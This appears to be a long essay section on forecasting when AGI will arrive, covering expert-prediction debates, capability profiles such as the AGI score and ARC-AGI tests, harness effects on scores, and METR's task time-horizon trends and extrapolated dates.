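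The part of his argument about forecasting is the more serious objection to judging by the state of research. Experts may be unable to recognise that a breakthrough is close, even when they are about to make it themselves. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw one in Chicago.

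Yudkowsky chose these examples because they are striking, so they don't show how often experts get it wrong. Fermi's 90% also left a one-in-ten chance that he was wrong, which makes it a reasonable forecast. But Yudkowsky's argument was that such estimates mostly express "I don't see how to do this", and that experts feel much the same way two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before it. If he was right, an expert's sense of difficulty is very weak evidence of how far away a breakthrough is.

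Two features of research make this worse. First, the people who know most determine when a breakthrough happens, while everyone else judges from an older or less complete picture. Second, tools improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it takes for anything the whole field can do with neural networks to become something one computer science graduate can do in a week. The most common answer was five, so a researcher who finds today's systems painfully hard to build has learned little about how hard they will be to build in 2031.

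Achieved milestones are ambiguous too. People once expected that a program would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. Deep Blue's win mostly showed that chess did not require it. Yudkowsky expects this to keep happening, because the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated most. The short Turing tests look like a good example.

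A comment on Yudkowsky's essay shows how uncertainty can persist right up to the event. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 rolls. After a hundred failures they should still expect to need 20 more, even just before the roll that succeeds. If AGI depends on one insight that has the same chance of arriving each year, watching the field gives no reason to expect it sooner.

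The conclusion changes if AGI needs several separate advances and we can count them. Someone who needs to roll ten 1s should expect 200 rolls at the start, 100 more after the fifth 1, and 20 more after the ninth. How well we can estimate the remaining time from the state of research therefore depends on whether researchers can identify the remaining steps in advance. Hassabis's list assumes that they can. Yudkowsky thought that even after the next breakthrough, nobody would know how many more were needed for AGI.

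None of this supports Kurzweil's dates. Yudkowsky thought that people could rarely predict the timing of a major development with confidence more than a year or two ahead, and that most confident dates for AGI, near or far, weren't based on any model of progress. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other was 80 to 90% accuracy on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles in the Metaculus checklist. The best result at the time was 50 to 60%.

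Although the panellists were nervous, one of them made a specific research prediction about Winograd schemas that seems to have held. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, scored about 71% on the schemas when it came out in February 2019, roughly two years after the panel.

### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) disputed Yudkowsky's account of how people respond to danger. Real fire alarms often fail to get people out of buildings, and in a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment the group stayed put while an alarm rang. People more often escalate gradually, as when one person mentions a smell, another agrees, and someone goes to look. Concern about the ozone layer grew this way. A few scientists investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences judged in 1976 that the evidence was strong, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Similarly, a few biologists worried about recombinant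 DNA experiments, and their concern led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, although other scientists opposed them to the end.

Grace accepts that embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but she thinks the evidence and discussion will keep developing until AGI arrives, so people can adjust as they go. Someone who says "AI is frightening" is asking others to trust their judgement. It is easier to point to a particular system and let people see for themselves, and even an ambiguous result can help with this.

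She is persuasive about how people come to act, but her cases offer much less evidence about timing. The ozone scientists did not need to predict when someone would invent something. A society could respond sensibly to each new AI result and still have no idea whether AGI was three years away or thirty.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Grace's *Beyond fire alarms* accepted that most dangers have no alarm, but argued that this is a serious problem because creating shared knowledge of a danger takes effort and nobody has made that effort in advance. Grace points out that people build fire alarms and decide beforehand what to do when they ring. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments do something similar for AI by deciding now to revise their assumptions if, for example, AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or substantially automate more than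 half of AI research. Officials could still argue about whether a system had met a condition, but the condition would be harder to dismiss as irrelevant if they had agreed on it beforehand.

### Why planners still need dates

A list of solved problems doesn't show how far away AGI is unless someone also estimates what remains and how fast researchers are solving it. Etzioni wanted to replace speculation about dates with evidence, but in the same article he wrote, without offering a calculation, that AI was "decades away" from the versatile abilities of a five-year-old child. People who judge by the state of research often end up with a date anyway, and it is better to state that date openly and show the reasoning.

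Some decisions can wait for evidence. Sarma and colleagues think, for example, that help for displaced workers can follow what happens in the labour market. But other preparations take years. Suppose a government needs four years to write a safety law, pass it and hire inspectors. If it expects AGI at the start of 2030, it had to begin by the start of 2026, but if it expects AGI in 2045, it can wait until 2041. Officials who don't start because they refuse to consider any date are acting as if AGI were more than four years away.

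The critic who replied to Etzioni compared waiting for a canary to refusing to fund pandemic preparation until a local outbreak began to spread. The outbreak would be a real warning, but it would come too late for any preparation that takes years. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument with an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately. Anyone who proposed to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when, which requires at least a rough date.

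Planners can prepare for AGI without settling on one year. Sarma and colleagues suggest using AGI forecasts as military planners use scenarios, preparing for any that are plausible and would have serious consequences without first agreeing on how likely each is. I think this goes slightly too far, because budgets are limited and a 2% chance of AGI by 2029 justifies much less spending than a 40% chance. But planners can start work before they agree on the exact probability.

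### What an observer in 2019 could have known about 2023

By the spring of 2023 the public could use ChatGPT and GPT-4, which held long conversations, wrote working programs and did well on many school exams. How much of this could a careful observer have predicted at the end of 2019?

The dated forecasts were little help. Kurzweil's 2029 date implied nothing specific about 2023, and his prediction for 2023, about the price of computing power, was wrong by his own figures. The 2016 survey's date for when a machine could write a good high-school essay was about three years too late, but still close enough to help a school decide when to rethink homework.

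The research offered better clues. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on a large amount of web text, with little of the task-by-task human guidance that Etzioni considered typical of machine learning. According to a comment on the reply to Etzioni, GPT-2 still raised the best language-model score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, while people scored about 92%. Fewer than three more gains of that size would close the gap. An observer could reasonably have expected much better language understanding within four years. But one benchmark could not justify enough confidence in the method to predict that it would produce a useful programmer.

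Etzioni knew the field well and still judged its state very differently. His example in early 2020 was Alexa, a consumer product well behind the best research systems. In October 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3, he told Stanford HAI that he would not rely on GPT-3 for the SAT. He was right about that model, which made huge errors, but less than three years later OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT's mathematics section.

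Etchemendy thought the approach was wrong because, by his calculation, GPT-3 had trained on 57 billion times as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. He had misstated the size of its training data, and the true ratio was in the hundreds. Models still need far more text than people do, so he had identified a real weakness, but the approach was working much better by 2023 despite it.

Hindsight makes the clues look clearer than they were. In 2019 game-playing systems were at least as impressive as GPT-2, and self-driving cars had attracted far more money. An observer who expected the same progress in all three would have been right about language and too optimistic about cars. At most, an observer could justifiably have concluded that language models were improving quickly by a general method, that they might be able to hold a real conversation by 2023, and that nobody knew how much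 further they would get.

### Turning the date into something to check

The state of research is the better guide to what AI can do now and what it might do in the next year or two. It can also show, long before the deadline, that a dated forecast has gone wrong. Dates are necessary for deciding when to start work that takes years, and a forecaster who gives one commits to a rate of progress that later evidence can contradict. Neither method shows how many unnoticed obstacles remain.

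Hassabis's three problems show how the methods combine. Suppose continuous learning, long-term memory and uneven reasoning would each take about two years to solve. If researchers have to solve these one after another, AGI is about six years away, near the end of 2032. If they can work on all three at once, it might take only two years, until the end of 2028. A forecaster would then add time for anything missing from the list, since solving all three might not be enough for AGI.

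Kurzweil's date is easier to judge when we compare it with the problems that remain. For AGI to arrive by the end of 2029, researchers must solve all of them in about three years. If they have to solve Hassabis's three in sequence, at an even pace, the first solution should come by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, either the problems are easier to solve together than one at a time, or 2029 is too early.

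## Measuring what present systems can and cannot do

Hassabis's three problems are areas where AI is weak. To measure how weak, researchers draw up a profile of abilities, with a separate score for each. They choose the abilities, set several tasks for each, and compare the results with those of a specified group of people. They also decide which tools the system may use, since a model with a search engine can look up historical facts instead of recalling them. Each of these choices affects the scores, and so does the method of averaging if they want a single number.

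### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known profile. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, which is very close to Kurzweil's "educated human". Gary Marcus, who doubts Kurzweil's date, is one of the paper's 33 authors, so this may be the closest thing to a test both men could accept.

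The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built it over decades by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, left out physical skills, and gave each 10% of the total score. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
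|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
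| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy a text quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not handle at all in these tests. GPT-5 still failed completely in only one area, storing new long-term memories. Users may not notice this failure, because a model can keep a very long conversation or an entire codebase in its working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one uses a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

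The totals look more precise than they are. People assess the definition's list of tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and the paper acknowledges that other graders could reach different totals. Some of the example questions come from published exams, which models may have seen in training.

GPT-5's score of zero for "adaptation", the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback, already looks doubtful. The example given is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. But in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), GPT-5 worked out all six rules in the easy version of this test and sorted 83% of the cards correctly. The two teams may have presented the cards differently, for example as pictures in the test that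 produced the zero and as text in the other. If so, the zero reflects difficulty reading images more than difficulty adapting.

Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) relied on their published scores for its frontier model. The 57% score is therefore more than a year old and describes a model that several others have since surpassed.

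Tests designed for people may also not measure the same thing in machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a standardised test gives repeatable results but isn't necessarily valid for AI. A person who can repeat a long string of digits backwards probably has a good working memory for other things too, because these abilities tend to go together in people. A language model might repeat thousands of digits and still lose track of where the rooms in a house are.

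### What the weights and the average do

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that abilities differ in how much else depends on them. A slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, but a system that retains nothing can't build on its experience, and equal weights penalise both failures by the same amount. He proposes basing the weights mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. In his illustrative version, reasoning counts for 14%, mathematics and knowledge for 13% each, and speed for 6%.

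These weights don't do what Reynolds wants, because memory storage, the failure that worried him most, counts for 7% of the score instead of 10%, so a system without it loses less. They also raise GPT-5's published score from 57% to 64% and GPT-4's from 27% to 30%, because they favour the academic abilities in which the models are strongest. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point and says that laboratories should replace them as they learn what happens when each ability fails in an AI. Correlations between people's test scores are a poor substitute for that evidence, since almost everyone who took the tests had a long-term memory.

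The averaging rule matters far more than the weights. Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. The arithmetic mean is 81%, which seems close to human level. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one score is zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these as two members of one family, the generalised means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and a chosen exponent p:

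Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. In the example, the result is 81% at p = 1, 73% at p = 0.5, and zero at p = 0 and below.

Fourati averages the results over all values of the exponent p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. He considers 24% more realistic than 57%, partly because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult puzzle test. That agreement now looks like a coincidence, because a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, passed 90% on the same test in 2026, and we have no reason to think it would score 90% on Fourati's measure.

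Negative exponents also fail when a score is exactly zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, one ten-thousandth of 1%. This raises the geometric mean in our example from zero to 23%. Using 1% instead would have raised it to 57%. His geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 comes from the same substitution, and the true value is zero. The measure is hard to interpret because a model that remembered one fact in a hundred would score 57% in our example, while one that remembered nothing would score zero, even though the two would be almost equally forgetful.

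The appropriate average depends on the question. The lowest score shows whether a system meets the definition of AGI, because the definition requires all ten abilities. The arithmetic mean is better for showing whether systems are improving, because it rises with progress in any domain, while the geometric mean would have stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The choice matters only until every score reaches 100%, when all the averages agree. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

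### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

One of Google DeepMind's two proposed measures of progress towards AGI is its 2023 Levels of AGI framework, which grades systems by the share of skilled people they outperform. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI beats 50% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" AGI beats 90%. The framework's 2025 update put existing systems below both, at "emerging".

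Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues set out the company's newer framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026). They argue that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, covered too little of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. They propose testing ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

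| | Levels of AGI (2023) | Cognitive framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Ten cognitive faculties |
| Tests | No fixed set | Private tasks in varied formats, which outsiders check |
| Comparison group | Adults skilled at the task | A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school |
| Result | One level for the whole system | A percentile for each faculty, with its uncertainty |
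| Present systems | "Emerging" | No results published with the framework |

How capable a system looks can depend on which people it is compared with. Most adults can't translate a contract from Korean into Portuguese, so a mediocre translation program would beat nearly all of a representative sample, but it might still do worse than most professional translators. Skilled workers are the better comparison for predicting whether an employer could use the system in their place. Comparison with a representative sample is better for finding basic weaknesses, because it reveals tasks that almost anyone can do but the system cannot.

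Percentiles can exaggerate small differences, so a reader would need the raw scores as well. If nearly everyone in the sample recognises 99 objects out of 100, a system that recognises 97 will rank near the bottom, although the difference would hardly matter in practice.

Burnell and colleagues' method is more rigorous than the AGI score, but they illustrated it only with imaginary systems, while the AGI score has produced results. They say that good private tests don't yet exist for much of the list, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

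*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight groups of abilities for several models. The models differed in overall level but had similar strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning actions, working out how to use things to reach a goal, and object permanence (knowing that something still exists when it is out of sight). Babies begin to grasp object permanence in their first year, so how hard an ability is for humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for these systems.

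*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) found similarly uneven results in professional work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 55 to 85% on tasks in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50 to 55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. The paper suggests this is partly because developers train models much more on tasks close to programming than on specialised professional work. If that is right, companies could close some of these gaps just by training on more varied work.

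### The ARC-AGI tests

A profile mostly shows what a system can already do, and a company can raise many of the scores by training the system on similar tasks. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns tasks it could not have practised.

The first version, from 2019, uses small grids of coloured squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, green lines run across a black background, and every area they completely enclose turns yellow. Most people see this in seconds. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to do well on such puzzles. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that o3 cost about $30 per puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one.

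ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid, but solvers must combine rules or treat shapes as symbols. In one puzzle, a key assigns a colour to each number of holes, and the solver has to count the holes in each of several irregular shapes and recolour it to match. In April 2025 o3 scored 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, while ordinary people averaged 60%. About 15 months later GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on both versions at a negligible cost per puzzle, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

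ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. There are 135 of them, according to notes by the blogger ddxgz, and they come with no instructions, rules or stated goal. In one game, the player steers a block around a map and has to learn by trial and error that touching certain tiles changes a pattern the block carries, and that this pattern must match the one on a door before the moves run out. The test measures how efficiently a system learns, so hundreds of wasted actions count against it even if it eventually wins.

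When ARC-AGI-3 launched, even the best models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The next models released, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 scored between 8 and 9%, about 20 times as much as GPT-5.5. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with different software around it.

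### What the harness gap shows

The harness is the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory during a test. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, obtained the 62.7% with a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that the other harness, a "provider adapter", preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. This presumably means Astra doesn't have to repeat earlier reasoning during a game that takes dozens of moves.

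The same model gained 37 points on the same test because of the software around it, called the harness. A score on this test therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, and anyone who quotes a score should say which harness produced it.

The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing Astra with its rivals. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that other developers can't use OpenAI's adapter and might have gained just as much from one of their own. There is a reasonable case for using 99.9% to compare Astra with people, since human players remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, with its built-in tools, and giving the human participants the same tools. They admit the awkward consequence that a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone writes better software for it, much as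 a person might when given a calculator.

The gap also suggests that Astra did worse on the standard harness in large part because it had no way to keep its reasoning during a game, which would be easier to fix than an inability to reason. But the adapter may help in other ways too, and Live Science reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize would have to change one feature of the harness at a time to show how much each contributes.

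Either figure is remarkable for a test on which no model had reached 1% in March. Live Science reports that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions per level on average. According to Semafor, Chollet said at the launch that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, so Astra's result counts as real progress by his standard.

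That is a weaker claim than Semafor's headline, which said a test "will warn when AGI arrives", and much weaker than what some executives have said. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. As AGI Society points out, neither gave a definition or named a test. ARC Prize says that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because its games are closed and deterministic. Nothing outside the game matters, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. By contrast, a manager who tries the same approach with two employees may get different results.

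### Continual learning and long-term memory

Language models can pick up a rule during a conversation, as Astra does in ARC-AGI-3, but unlike people, they usually don't retain it for the next one, because developers fix their parameters at the end of training. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that Astra invents its own notation to keep track of an unfamiliar environment, and does so more efficiently than the median person, but then discards the notation and can't build on it in the next task.

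GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this ability. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, consider it the most uncertain of the remaining gaps. They sort the advances AI still needs into three sizes: ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models of 2024, and "paradigm shifts" such as the type of network behind all current language models. They expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except this one, which they think needs a standard breakthrough.

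Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast. His threshold is slightly too low for his argument, because a model with full marks in nine domains and 51% in memory storage would pass it with about half of the hardest problem still unsolved.

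chrhenning, in *Continual Learning*, argues that nobody can forecast this at all, because a score that has never left zero provides no trend to extend. It is true that the trend is missing, and Khoja's dates rest on his judgement that the problem resembles earlier ones that researchers solved. But a forecaster can still spread the probability over many years, and a zero on a coarse test may hide some progress. The storage tasks in the AGI score carry only ten points between them, so early improvements might not earn any.

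Researchers disagree more deeply about what would count as a solution. Many chatbots can save notes about a user and read them back later. A chatbot that looks up your grocery list in its notes has correctly answered one of the example questions in the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a contortion, since they say retrieving text from a database is no substitute for memory that learns from experience. Burnell and colleagues deliberately ignore the mechanism and measure only how well the whole system keeps track of information over time. Under their approach, the notes would count as long as the human participants could take notes too.

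Notes are much better suited to grocery lists than to skills. Someone who has spent a month learning how a particular client likes to negotiate could not write most of it down, and a model with a perfect record of every meeting would still have to work it all out again each time. To check whether a system has retained what it learned, Reynolds suggests teaching it something, closing the session, waiting, and then testing it without the earlier text or any outside support. Any laboratory could run this test. He would also retest the whole profile under changed conditions and calculate how well the new scores correlate with the old, but the correlation would still be perfect if every score fell by half.

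### Reliability

A system that can do a task once may not be able to do it every time. According to Huxiu, the longest task a leading model can handle alone shrinks from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Even 80% is low for most jobs. If a project has five stages and each must succeed before the next can start, a system that completes each stage 80% of the time will finish the project only about a third of the time.

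False answers are part of the same problem. GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that models take without internet access. Khoja and Hiscott were fairly optimistic about this in 2025 because Anthropic's Claude models invented answers far less often, at a rate approaching that of humans. But a model that is better overall doesn't necessarily give fewer false answers. In 2026, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that GPT-5.5 led an index of ten tests of useful work and was also more likely than its competitors to give wrong answers confidently.

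Poor judgement is harder to measure than factual errors. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. This is only one shop, and many new shops with human managers also lose money. But a competent manager would not have made those particular mistakes, and exam questions about business would not have revealed them.

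### Vision and the physical world

The AGI score also showed large gaps in vision, but progress there is more encouraging. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 44% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 71% in 2025, while people average 89%. On MindCube, which tests whether a system can keep track of where it is, GPT-4o scored 39% and GPT-5 scored 60%.

Some apparent failures of reasoning may be failures of perception. On a visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of each problem instead of the picture. When one engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, the models' scores dropped sharply, though people would hardly have noticed the difference.

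Models were much further behind at understanding how objects behave. In IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, models watch short videos and judge whether the events are physically possible. The best models of 2025 did slightly better than guessing. Khoja and Hiscott, who collected all these results, would not be surprised if ordinary engineering improved this score too, but they had no trend to support that. The figures are now a year old.

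### Those who doubt that language models suffice

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models don't understand the physical world and may need fundamental advances to do so. The IntPhys 2 result offers limited support for his view. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, or around the mid-2030s.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems: hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them, and that scaling up the models will not help.

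The list is good, but the post's claim of no progress is now hard to defend. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people has made some progress on generalisation, at least in small artificial worlds. The claim is easier to defend for continual learning, where the published score is still zero, and for data efficiency, since models need far more text than any person reads.

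Another post on the forum, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, rejects the date that Kurzweil's deadline implies. It argues largely from AI's record outside the laboratory, saying that AI has not replaced human translators, has had little clear effect on productivity, and has made dismal progress in robotics. These observations are a useful check on test scores, because a system with every ability of an educated adult should be able to do such an adult's job. However, they lag behind changes in the systems, because companies take years to reorganise their work around a new tool.

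Models have solved most of the puzzles that doubters used to cite. The doubters' case now depends on abilities that show up over weeks, such as learning a job and doing it dependably, so a test of those abilities has to last for weeks too.

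## Measuring how fast capabilities are improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task by how long skilled people need to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Horizons are measured in minutes and hours, so a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when models will reach a horizon of one working month, much as Kurzweil extended the trend in computing power.

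METR chose to measure task length because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. It made this observation in the post that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The version of the test that METR released in January 2026, called Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

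1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times, in a harness that gives it tools. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
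3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. It falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

If h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of a task and k is the steepness of the curve, then:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

When t equals h, the odds are 1, or one success for each failure. An 80% success rate means odds of 4. The leading model that Huxiu described had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which makes k about 0.6. At that value, doubling the task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

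Extrapolating the same curve to 99% success shortens the horizon to about 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. Even as an extrapolation, the figure shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that has to be right nearly every time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also requires that a task can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems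 do not count as a thousand-hour task.

The people METR hires are new to the project. An employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much faster, so METR compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or a freelancer.

These are some of the estimates that METR (2026) published in January with the new version:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
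| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made recent values up to 20% too high. The correction would delay a date extrapolated from the table by only a month or two.

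### From a doubling time to a date

The arrival-year formula from Kurzweil's calculation also works with hours of human work in place of computation. A working month of about 167 hours is 31 times Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, or almost exactly five doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is about eight and a half doublings away.

METR's January table gives three doubling times, depending on when the trend line starts. The dates below all start from Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

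| Models included | Doubling time | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | After 2.7 years, in July 2028 | After 4.6 years, in mid-2030 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | After 1.8 years, in September 2027 | After 3.1 years, in December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | After 1.2 years, in February 2027 | After 2.1 years, in December 2027 |

Changing where the window starts moves the projected date for a one-month horizon by a year and a half, and the date for a one-year horizon by two and a half years. The starting level matters much less. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were at either end of its wide confidence interval, the February 2027 date would move by about three months. If AGI requires a one-year horizon, the trends from the two shorter windows reach it well before Kurzweil's deadline, but the trend from the longest window reaches it too late.

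A short window makes sense if the rate of progress changed in 2024. Late that year OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and companies began spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. If this sped up progress, data from earlier years are a poor guide to the current rate. But it may have been a one-off gain. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training budgets, so companies could increase spending on it very quickly at first. Once it is a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

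Short windows also contain few models, so one strong release near the end can steepen the trend line. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, METR's fit since 2024, on the same version of the test, gave 109 days, shorter than his estimate for either year. Greenblatt had also thought there were fairly strong arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by that August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two.

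Re-examining the same data points can't settle which window to use, and a forecaster who chooses the window after seeing the dates can get almost any date they like. It is safer to calculate the dates for all three windows, then wait for new models' results and check which line came closest.

### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

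Going from 320 minutes to a 40-hour week takes 2.9 doublings. The trend since 2024 reaches 40 hours in August 2026, the trend since 2023 in December 2026, and the trend since 2019 in June 2027. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the trend since 2024 was the most accurate and the trend since 2019 was much too slow. A 40-hour horizon in September that doubles every 3.6 months would reach one month in April 2027.

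This is only a rough test. "About a working week" is a second-hand summary, and METR changed its tasks again, so the line's two endpoints come from different versions of the task set. The test also gives no evidence about which rate will hold in the future.

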